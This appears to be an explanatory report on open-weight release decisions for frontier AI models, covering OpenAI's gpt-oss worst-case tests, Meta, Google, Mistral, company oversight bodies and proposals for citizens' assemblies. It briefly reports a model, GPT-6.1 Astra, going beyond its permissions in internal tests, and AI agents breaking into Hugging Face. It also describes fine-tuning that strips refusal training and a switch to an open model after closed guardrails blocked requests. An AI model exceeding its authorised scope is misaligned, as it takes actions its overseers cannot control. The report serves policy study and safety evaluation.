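# Democratic decisions on the open release of frontier AI models

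## What open-weight release is, and two meanings of "democratic"

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training, the long and expensive computation in which a model learns from data, produces these weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Today the developer, meaning the company, institute or collaboration that trained the model and holds its weights, decides whether to publish them. This decision matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Some proposals would give all or part of the decision to a release body, an outside body that answers to the public. The AI and Democracy Foundation, for example, designs and promotes processes of this kind.

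Someone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model on private machines, study its inner workings, build products on it and pass copies to others. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. They usually cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, whereas open source in science and software traditionally means that all of it is public. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) use the term more loosely in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They count any publicly and freely available model as open-source, without precise requirements on the licence, so most of their argument also applies to open-weight models.

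Licences also vary. Alibaba put a small version of its Qwen 3.8-Max model under a permissive licence and restricted commercial use of the largest version, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised by the Japanese trade outlet @IT in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited, and conclude that technical access to the weights is a more pressing concern than the legal terms.

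### From full secrecy to full publication

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of release options from fully closed to fully open. When a model is fully closed, perhaps only a select group of developers knows that it exists. Under structured access, people use the model through a controlled service while the developer keeps the weights. OpenAI offered GPT-4 this way, through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests to the model. Under gated access, the developer approves applicants one by one and may give them the weights. In a more open release, anyone can download the weights but some components stay private. Many of the models that the industry calls open are released this way. When a model is fully open, every part of the system is public. A developer can also use staged release, widening access in steps with a check before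 each one.

A model's actual position on this range can differ from its official one. Meta at first gave the weights of its LLaMA language model only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, but a week later someone leaked them and anyone could download them. Google Research withheld the code for a technique that imitates artistic styles, citing the risk of misleading images. Within 11 days, one person had reproduced the technique on Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, and published the result. Based on both cases, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues advise judging a sharing policy by its likely effect. If a release body approves a model for researchers only, everyone may end up with access unless the developer can keep the weights secure.

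### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer cannot recall weights once they are public, because deleting the original page does not remove the copies that people have posted elsewhere or kept on their own machines. A developer that discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues note that users who want to exploit the flaw have an incentive to keep the old version.

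Publishing a model's weights removes most of its safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains which protections survive publication. Monitoring, automatic screening of requests and bans on abusive users all depend on control over access, which a developer does not have over copies on other people's computers. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for ordinary purposes, a change that standard evaluations often miss.

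A safety test before publication therefore covers the model as the developer made it, and provides much less information about the versions that others will make from it. Testing cannot reveal the full range of a model's behaviour under structured access either, but there the developer can still respond by tightening a filter, closing an account or withdrawing the model. A developer that withholds weights can also publish them later, whereas publication cannot be reversed. This difference is a reason for care before publication, but it does not settle whether to publish, because withholding also has disadvantages for as long as it lasts.

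### What openness offers and what it risks

When a model's weights are not released, people forgo benefits, several of which AISI describes. An organisation can host an open-weight model privately, so that no data goes back to the provider, which matters to anyone with confidential records. It can adapt the model to its own task and rely on it for years, because no provider can alter or discontinue its copy. It may also pay much less. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI's cost per task at advertised prices was $15.17 for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

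The other main argument for open release is competition. Critics of restriction fear that if a few companies control access to the strongest models, innovation will slow, outside scrutiny will weaken and very few people will control AI's future. In July 2026 the White House signalled possible bans on Chinese models, many of them open-weight. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then published a letter against restrictions on open models, which 235 companies had signed by that weekend, according to @IT. Some signatories have a commercial stake. Nvidia, for example, publishes open models partly to sell more hardware. There is little evidence on the size of the economic benefit. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models and had to infer their value from research on open science and open-source software.

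Open release also carries risks of misuse. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues worry most about models that help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They also dispute the comparison with ordinary software, where publishing the code tends to help defenders more than attackers because many people find and repair faults. Faults in an AI model take longer to study, the repairs are seldom simple, and they may never reach copies already in use. In 2023 they thought that models were arguably not yet capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. Their concern about cyberattacks has since become more concrete. *Open-weight models*, a running list by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 finding that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users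 received the update. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against treating that as evidence of safety. How much a given danger should count also depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face first turned to closed frontier models for help with its defence. Their guardrails blocked the requests, @IT reports, so Hugging Face used an open-weight GLM model instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls this overstated, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a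 week and a hospital cannot. The episode is good evidence that restrictions aimed at attackers can also stop defenders, but it is little evidence of whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights overall.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are months behind the frontier. If they were years behind, few of their releases would raise these questions. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores.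 If the open-weight model's central estimate must be higher, the lag grows to six months. Even six months may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

In the more recent *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka takes scores at face value, which is closer to Epoch's stricter test, so his 93 days is better compared with Epoch's six months than with its four. That comparison is not enough to conclude that the gap has halved, because Raschka uses a different index and reports single models on a single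 day, while Epoch reports an average over five months.

AISI measured only cyber capability. In July 2026 it found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models four months older on 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that in a joint test by the two institutes, Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published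 in October 2026, reports that gap for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cyber index. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the two results do not establish that the cyber gap widened over the summer.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* forecasts a nine-month lag for Chinese models, on the grounds that American export rules are cutting their developers off from advanced chips and that closed developers are making it harder to train a rival model on their models' outputs. Measured lags for the leading open-weight models range from about three to seven months, so if a release body spent half a year on one frontier model, another developer might well have published a comparable one before the body finished.

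### Two claims that share a word

Many developers who publish their models' weights describe the practice as democratic. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, adopted the motto "AI by the people, for the people". Researchers also commonly use the term, often vaguely. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers that use it and found that 59% do not explain how the democratising happens and 75% do not state its purpose. When a purpose is stated, it is mainly wider access and use.

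Seger, Ovadya and colleagues separate four things that people mean by the democratisation of AI:

- Democratising use makes AI systems easier for many people to use.
- Democratising development lets more people help to design, adapt and build them.
- Democratising profits spreads the money that AI earns, for instance through taxation or through a binding promise by companies to give away part of any extraordinary gains.
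- Democratising governance brings democratic processes into decisions about how people use, develop, share and regulate AI.

Stable Diffusion shows how a release can serve some of these and not others. Anyone who accepted the terms could download the model, run it on a home computer and modify it, which served use and development. Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive, defended this by saying that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam "besides the Vietnamese". But the company made the decision to publish itself, and neither the Vietnamese nor the artists and others whom the model's images might affect had a say in it. Making the model free to download also did not by itself share profits.

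The two meanings can also conflict. If a public decided that some kinds of model should stay restricted, following that decision would be democratic governance, but it would leave fewer people able to use or develop those models. Restriction might be sensible for some applications. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery tool that directly benefits a fairly small circle of researchers and could also help someone find new toxins. A designated team could run the tool under controls while the resulting medicines went to everyone who needed them.

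These are two separate claims, and a person can accept one without accepting the other. The first is that open release is democratic because it spreads access and power. This has some merit, since anyone who holds the weights can use them without permission, and no company can later take them away. But the power spreads unevenly. Kimi K3 is too large to run locally in practice, according to @IT, so organisations with large computing resources benefit first. Individuals may not have to wait very long, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less. People who never download a model gain no power from its release, even if they bear some of the harm.

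The second claim is that the choice to release should itself be democratic. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) supports this claim, arguing that democratising AI effectively requires democratic governance, above all for decisions that affect society as a whole. The claim does not favour closed models. A public that heard the arguments might choose full publication, and open release would then be democratic in both senses. It might also choose structured access, and supporters of the second claim would have to accept that even if it left power over the model with the company that built it.

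## How developers decide on release now

The developer of a frontier model decides for itself whether to publish the weights, offer the model only as a service, or hold it back. Several of the largest companies make this decision under a safety framework, a set of rules they publish on which capabilities trigger which safeguards or stop a release. The best-documented open-weight case is probably gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI published its tests, and one of the outside reviewers later published its own account of the process.

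### The steps inside a company

OpenAI's safety framework is the Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy that sets the company's precautions according to the risks of a model. OpenAI wrote these rules, applies them and can change them. Under the version of April 2025, which applied to gpt-oss, a release goes through six steps:

1. Staff test what the model can do. They track three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The testers supply evidence but have no veto.
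2. Staff compare the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, for example, it would have to give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The comparison is partly a matter of judgement, since the framework lets OpenAI weigh all the available evidence and does not tie the result to a single score.
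3. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews the testing and makes a recommendation. It can advise against a release but cannot forbid one.
4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. He can refuse a release that the advisers support or approve one that they oppose.
5. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of board members, can review the decision and delay the release. The full board can reverse it.
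6. OpenAI publishes a model card, a document that describes the model, its tests and its safeguards. Most outsiders see the evidence for the first time at this point, when the model is already out.

Reaching a threshold does not by itself stop a release. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in it had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and it held back a larger training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra is Critical because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security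 flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, judged them good enough, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

Most such protections would not survive publication of the weights. Before an open-weight release, a developer therefore needs evidence that the model stays below the threshold even after a hostile actor modifies it. OpenAI set out to produce that evidence for gpt-oss.

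### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI had kept the weights of its main language models private for years. In a public Reddit session on 31 January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was discussing releasing weights and that he personally thought it had been "on the wrong side of history" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter was not its highest priority. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released two strong open-weight models, V3 and R1, so OpenAI also had a competitive reason to reconsider.

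On 18 February Altman asked users of X which model would be more useful for OpenAI's "next open source project". The options were a small model at the level of OpenAI's o3-mini, which would still need specialised chips (GPUs), and the best model that could run on a phone. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source* (2025) reported that the o3-mini option was leading with just over 12 hours to go, but it gave no vote totals, and the final count remains unconfirmed. The poll had no option to vote against an open model. Respondents were whichever X users saw the post and chose to answer, so they did not represent any wider public. OpenAI eventually released two sizes. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single data-centre GPU and outperforms o3-mini. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which suits a laptop better than a phone. How far the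 poll influenced either design is unknown.

OpenAI first planned to release the model early in the summer of 2025 and then moved the date back. About a week before the new date, it postponed the release indefinitely. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman as saying that the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He said care was needed because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." OpenAI published the weights and the model card on 5 August.

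#### The worst-case tests

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the danger by measuring how often a model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures the model as released, whereas a determined attacker would alter it first. The team, which worked at OpenAI, therefore altered gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on exercises from hacking competitions.

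The imagined attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The released model scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer, but after the malicious training it scored above the experts. Its refusal rate would therefore have been a very misleading measure of what an attacker could do with it.

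OpenAI judged that the altered models still fell short of its danger threshold. In biology they answered knowledge questions well but did worse than human experts at finding and fixing errors in laboratory procedures. On all but one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, they scored below its closed model o3, which it had already classed as below High. In cybersecurity the altered model did slightly worse than o3 on professional-level competition problems. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that none of the models tested could complete any of five simulated network attacks, even with hints. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even a well-equipped attacker would not bring gpt-oss-120b to High capability in either field.

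OpenAI also assessed marginal risk, meaning whether gpt-oss would give people dangerous biological abilities that existing open-weight models did not. Wallace and colleagues found that the altered model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models they compared, mostly by small margins. They concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. The comparison probably overstated the increase, because the team had trained gpt-oss for harm but had not trained the other models this way.

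The answer also depended on what other developers published while OpenAI was testing. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, compared the altered gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, then the most capable open-weight model available, and found that gpt-oss generally did better. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so OpenAI made the new comparison itself and judged both models competitive with the altered gpt-oss. This was a reasonable update, but it meant that OpenAI's own staff supplied the latest evidence on the point most favourable to release. It also shows a weakness in marginal risk as a test, because each release raises the baseline for the next, and a series of releases that each add only a little risk could add a great deal in total.

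#### What became of the outside advice

OpenAI invited three outside reviewers to examine the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. For instance, it added training data on laboratory errors and built a new test from procedures that were not available online. OpenAI listed the other three highly urgent recommendations and gave its reason for rejecting each. It decided against running a stronger testing set-up across all evaluations, for example, because it expected little additional gain.

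METR (2025) reports that OpenAI would consider only recommendations about better tests for catastrophic risks, and only if it could carry them out within 14 business days. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had also invited advice on safeguards. OpenAI did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea, and METR did not assess it. The review also did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result for others to build on. Excluding this scenario was a substantial gap, because publishing the weights makes it possible.

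METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight of them and partly addressed a ninth, which asked for clear criteria for classing a model's danger as High and for the reasoning behind them. In the model card, OpenAI lists this recommendation as implemented. METR disagrees because OpenAI had published neither the criteria nor the reasoning. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

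The missing criteria matter because the biology result was close. On three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, o3 had already scored above the expert baseline. The exception was ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in published laboratory procedures, so METR thought this test might largely determine whether a model counted as High. Every model OpenAI compared on it, including the altered gpt-oss, scored below the median expert's 42%. The models also fell short on the new troubleshooting test. These results support OpenAI's conclusion, but outsiders cannot check how much higher the scores would have needed to be to change it.

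METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, because OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential. The account came out on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after OpenAI released the weights.

OpenAI's researchers wrote that their results contributed to the decision to publish. They described the final judgement as holistic, also taking into account threat models and available safeguards. The model card describes the benefits of openness in general terms, such as the hope that open models will help in global health, where privacy and cost can limit the use of closed ones. OpenAI published a large amount of evidence about the danger, but much less about how it weighed that danger against the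 benefits.

### Meta, Google and Mistral

Meta also has a safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Under it, Meta tested Muse Spark, a closed model introduced in April 2026, for catastrophic risks. Meta states in its safety report that the model's chemical and biological capabilities would probably have counted as "high risk" before safeguards. With several layers of safeguards in place, Meta judged the model fit to run its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the next version, which Meta tested under the same framework and offered to outside developers through an API. Meta declined to release Muse Spark's weights, citing safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

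Four months later, on 10 August, Meta changed course and launched Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. It also promised an open version of Muse Spark. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay the same day in favour of American open models. He objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. Someone who accepts this policy argument would still need test results to judge whether a particular model is safe to publish.

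Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, about six months after withholding those of Muse Spark on safety grounds. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports Meta as saying that it gave the open model extra safety training, because others can modify open-weight models, and that the model passed release criteria derived from the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The article doesn't say what the criteria were or who applied them. The extra training may justify Meta's change of position, but the gpt-oss experiments are a reason for caution, because OpenAI's team removed nearly all of its own model's refusals with modest additional training. Evidence that Muse Spark Open stays below Meta's high-risk level after similar training would be more persuasive than evidence that the released version reliably refuses harmful requests.

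Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work (TechCentral.ie, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). It had recently launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model than Muse Spark Open, and kept it closed. Under this rule, a model can become eligible for release once Meta has built a better one, even though the older model is no safer than before. The rule protects Meta's commercial lead as well as the public, and outsiders cannot tell which consideration decided a given case.

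Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models and keeps its main Gemini models closed. Its 2025 model card for Gemma 3 describes "assurance evaluations", safety tests that staff outside the development team run to inform release decisions. These staff report notable results to an internal Responsibility and Safety Council. The separation makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the tests. Google does not disclose which results would have stopped the release of Gemma 3, or report any vote or dissent within the council. Wallace and colleagues criticise the practice of estimating a model's potential harm from its refusals, and name an earlier Gemma release as an example.

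On 6 October 2026, the French company Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 through its own service and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. They appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* confirms. The 23 days in between could have served as a staged release, but a check between stages has little force if the developer has already promised to publish.

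Mistral reports that its model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, which it calls the highest rate measured among open models. It also acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier, and it adjusted the safeguards accordingly. As with gpt-oss, the refusal rate gives little assurance that retrained versions would also refuse. Mistral told the public about a risk, which some developers don't do, but news.at reports no risk threshold above which the company would have withheld the weights.

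### Developers that publish no account of the choice

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the electronics company Xiaomi are among the most important Chinese publishers of open-weight models. They usually describe a new model's design, training and benchmark scores. None of them is publicly known to have explained how it made a particular decision to publish: who approved it, what finding would have prevented it, or whether anyone inside the company objected. They may well carry out internal reviews, but outsiders can't judge these decisions without a published account.

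This silence affects other developers' decisions too. OpenAI defended gpt-oss partly by comparing it with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, so part of its case rested on earlier releases whose developers had not given comparable reasons. A company with a careful process can therefore end up using a baseline set by companies whose processes outsiders cannot examine.

Law can limit all of these companies. TechCentral.ie notes that the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover and can require assessments before release. The EU also exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risks. However, a regulator that enforces a rule has a narrower task than a body that decides whether to publish a given model. None of the developers described here is known to have given an outside body a veto over publication.

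### Checks that claim independence

Two companies have created bodies to restrain their own management. In September 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into what it called an independent board oversight committee. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it can delay a launch until they address its concerns, Peters reported in The Verge. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, chaired it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All four also sat on OpenAI's board, so they were independent of the executives who wanted to launch a model, but not of the company. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on the company's social networks, is more separate from management but does not decide on AI releases.

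The committee's formal position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, gained the power to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company. The committee now belongs to the foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a release, under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorney general of Delaware. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. When OpenAI restructured, all the foundation's other directors sat on both boards, so they had a duty to the foundation's mission but were also responsible for the business that a halted release would hurt.

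OpenAI has disclosed no case in which the committee stopped a release that management wanted. The committee may still influence releases because executives drop plans they expect it to reject, or it may simply agree with management. Published minutes, or even a list of the releases the committee had reviewed and its conclusions, would help to distinguish these explanations.

Anthropic instead gave some power over its board to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic designed this power to grow over time to cover a majority of the board. The trustees appointed Jay Kreps, the head of a software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. They have no published veto over a launch,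 but a board that they had mostly chosen could replace the chief executive or tell him to hold a model back. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The Trust is not publicly known to have affected any decision about a particular model. It also has not faced the question of open weights in practice, because Anthropic has offered its Claude models only through controlled services. Both bodies can make it harder for commercial pressure alone to determine a release, but the public has no say in who sits on them, and people whom a release might harm cannot appeal to them.

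### A model that a company refused to release

Companies sometimes hold back their own products. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model planned for October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what it had permission to do.

The case has limited bearing on open weights because OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-6.1 Astra as a closed service and could have reversed the release. A closer parallel is Muse Spark, whose weights Meta refused to publish for about six months. Both companies were free to change their minds, and outsiders had no right to be heard before they did.

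The table compares the cases. In the column on outside vetoes, "None known" means that no body outside the company is publicly known to have had the power to block that particular decision. The column excludes general legal powers, such as those of the European Commission.

| Model | Decider | Criterion | Outside veto | Reasons published | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss (open-weight, August 2025) | OpenAI's leadership, after review by its Safety Advisory Group; a board committee could delay | Below High even after malicious fine-tuning; little added to existing open models | None known; three outside reviewers advised on the tests | Model card and research paper; exact biology thresholds withheld | Six months from Altman's remarks on Reddit to release |
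| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Astra (closed, shelved September 2026) | OpenAI; internal decision-maker not identified | Reliably staying within authorised scope | None known | Reason known from press reports | Shelved shortly before the planned October release |
| Meta Muse Glimmer (open-weight, August 2026) | Meta; internal decision-maker not identified | No model-specific threshold known | None known | General essay in favour of open models | Unknown |
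| Meta Muse Spark Open (open-weight, October 2026) | Meta; internal decision-maker not identified | Release criteria derived from its safety framework | None known | Statement that the model passed | About six months after the closed Muse Spark |
| Google Gemma 3 (open-weight, 2025) | Google, with an internal safety council informed of test results | Internal safety evaluations; stopping point unknown | None known | Model card, in general terms | Unknown |
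| Mistral Large 4 (open-weight, October 2026) | Mistral; internal decision-maker not identified | No stopping threshold known | None known | Safety figures and an acknowledged cyber risk | 23 days from preview to weights, with publication promised at the start |
| Models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi (open-weight) | The developer; internal decision-maker not identified | Unknown | None known | No known account of the decision to publish | Unknown |

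## Outside bodies that have been proposed

Most of the outside bodies that might hold a veto over publication are only proposals, and few of their designers had individual releases in mind. Some want the public to write general rules for developers to apply. Others want to change who owns or directs the company. California has passed laws on private auditors. The AI and Democracy Foundation comes closest to proposing a public decision on a particular high-stakes step, although it would not make the decision itself.

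### The AI and Democracy Foundation

The AI & Democracy Foundation is the operating name of Thoughtful Tech Project Inc, a California non-profit with 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities. Its strategy work develops ways to fill critical gaps in democratic systems, its capacity-building work expands the supply of processes that could fill those gaps, and its adoption work tries to get companies and governments to use them. Its preferred method is the citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people, chosen by lot to mirror a population, learn about a question, discuss it, and decide or advise.

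Other organisations run most of these assemblies. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Frequently asked questions* states that the foundation does "not primarily design or implement representative deliberative processes" itself, though it does offer developers help with process design, according to its *For AI companies*. The foundation's staff have between them designed or led more than 30 intensive deliberations for governments and public utilities. It also promotes the Democracy Levels, a scale that measures how much decision-making power has passed from a single authority to a democratic process.

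Aviv Ovadya, a founder of the foundation and now its chief executive, applied these ideas to open release in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy* (Ovadya 2023). He warned that powerful companies or authoritarian states might control the strongest AI systems alone, or that everyone might have unrestricted access to them and some people might use them to cause massive, irreversible harm. He accepted that open release reduces corporate control and makes research easier. But he noted that people had already retrained some of the most powerful open models to overcome their safeguards, and argued that because nobody can "unrelease" a model, a single actor could irreversibly affect the whole planet.

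Ovadya reported, without fully endorsing, the view that some releases might be dangerous enough to need a global ban. Governments would find it hard to agree on such a ban because AI changes quickly, the main parties distrust one another, and there is no widely trusted way to weigh conflicting ethical obligations. Ovadya thought representative deliberation could help with the last problem. For example, the United Nations could convene people from many countries to look for points of agreement on biosecurity. He presented this as a complement to negotiation between states, and warned that global agreements should cover only issues with significant effects on everyone.

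The claims that publication is irreversible and that its effects cross borders are hard to dispute. The case for deliberation is weaker, because an assembly cannot make a state comply with an agreement that the state never signed. This matters a great deal for open weights, since many of the leading publishers are Chinese. Ovadya thought that China might take part if it could control how the proceedings were broadcast at home. Parts of the country had run deliberations before, and Chinese citizens had joined a pilot of a global climate assembly. However, China would concede much less by taking part in a discussion than by letting its outcome stop a Chinese company from publishing a model.

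The foundation now has a more specific aim for companies, which is to help leading developers, over time, make "irrevocable governance commitments" that include democratic participation as a "trigger condition" for high-stakes decisions. This most likely means that a company would promise not to take certain decisions until a public process had taken place, and that later managers could not cancel the promise. The wording does not specify how binding the result would be, so a company could hold the promised assembly and then overrule it unless the commitment ruled that out. No company has publicly made such a commitment about its model weights.

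### How such a body might handle a release

The foundation has no known procedure for release cases. The account below is an inference from its general description of deliberation, and a real commitment would have to settle many of the details.

According to the foundation, a deliberation's remit, meaning the exact question the group must answer and the limits on its answer, can come from the organisation that commissions the process, from outsiders such as civil society groups, or from an automatic trigger. For example, a developer might promise to hold a public process before it publishes the weights of any model above a stated level of danger. If tests put a new model above that level, the process would begin automatically. The advantage of the trigger here is that the developer could not avoid an awkward question by declining to ask it.

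A convener, the organisation that commissions the deliberation and guarantees its rules, would arrange a lottery to select the members. The foundation describes groups of tens to thousands of people, who may spend more than forty hours on a question and are often paid for their time. The foundation might have helped write the developer's commitment and find specialists to run the process, but it would have no vote on the model.

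Experts would tell the members what the model could do, and the members would question them. The foundation wants deliberations to concentrate on values, such as how to distribute benefits and burdens, and to leave technical findings to experts. In the case of gpt-oss, experts would have reported how much biological capability the model gained from malicious fine-tuning. The assembly would then have judged whether a small addition to what existing open models could do was acceptable in return for cheaper and more private AI. The foundation acknowledges that technical questions and questions of value overlap. For example, an expert who calls an addition "small" is already partly judging whether it is acceptable.

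The assembly could answer yes or no, since the foundation counts "go"/"no go" decisions among those a deliberation can handle. It could also choose between full publication, access for approved researchers, a controlled service and a delay. The developer would then have to do what its commitment required.

Organising a new assembly for every model could take too long when competitors are only months apart. Ovadya described several alternatives in 2023. An assembly could meet every month or quarter and receive its question just before each meeting, or it could sit continuously. A smaller group could choose the questions for a larger one, as happens in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium. Ovadya did not have model releases in mind, but a fixed quarterly meeting would probably suit them best, because a developer could plan its testing around the date.

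Companies have tried parts of this approach. Ovadya worked with Twitter on a pilot that stalled when the company changed hands in 2022. Meta has held public deliberations on its policies, and OpenAI has funded experiments in democratic input. None is known to have decided whether a developer could publish a model's weights.

### Changing who controls the developer

A company might also give the public a share of control over its ordinary decisions. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues sketched several ways to do this in 2023. The mildest is for the developer to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal purpose beyond profit. Anthropic is already one. This form gives managers more freedom to put the public's interests ahead of the shareholders', but it does not require them to consult anyone.

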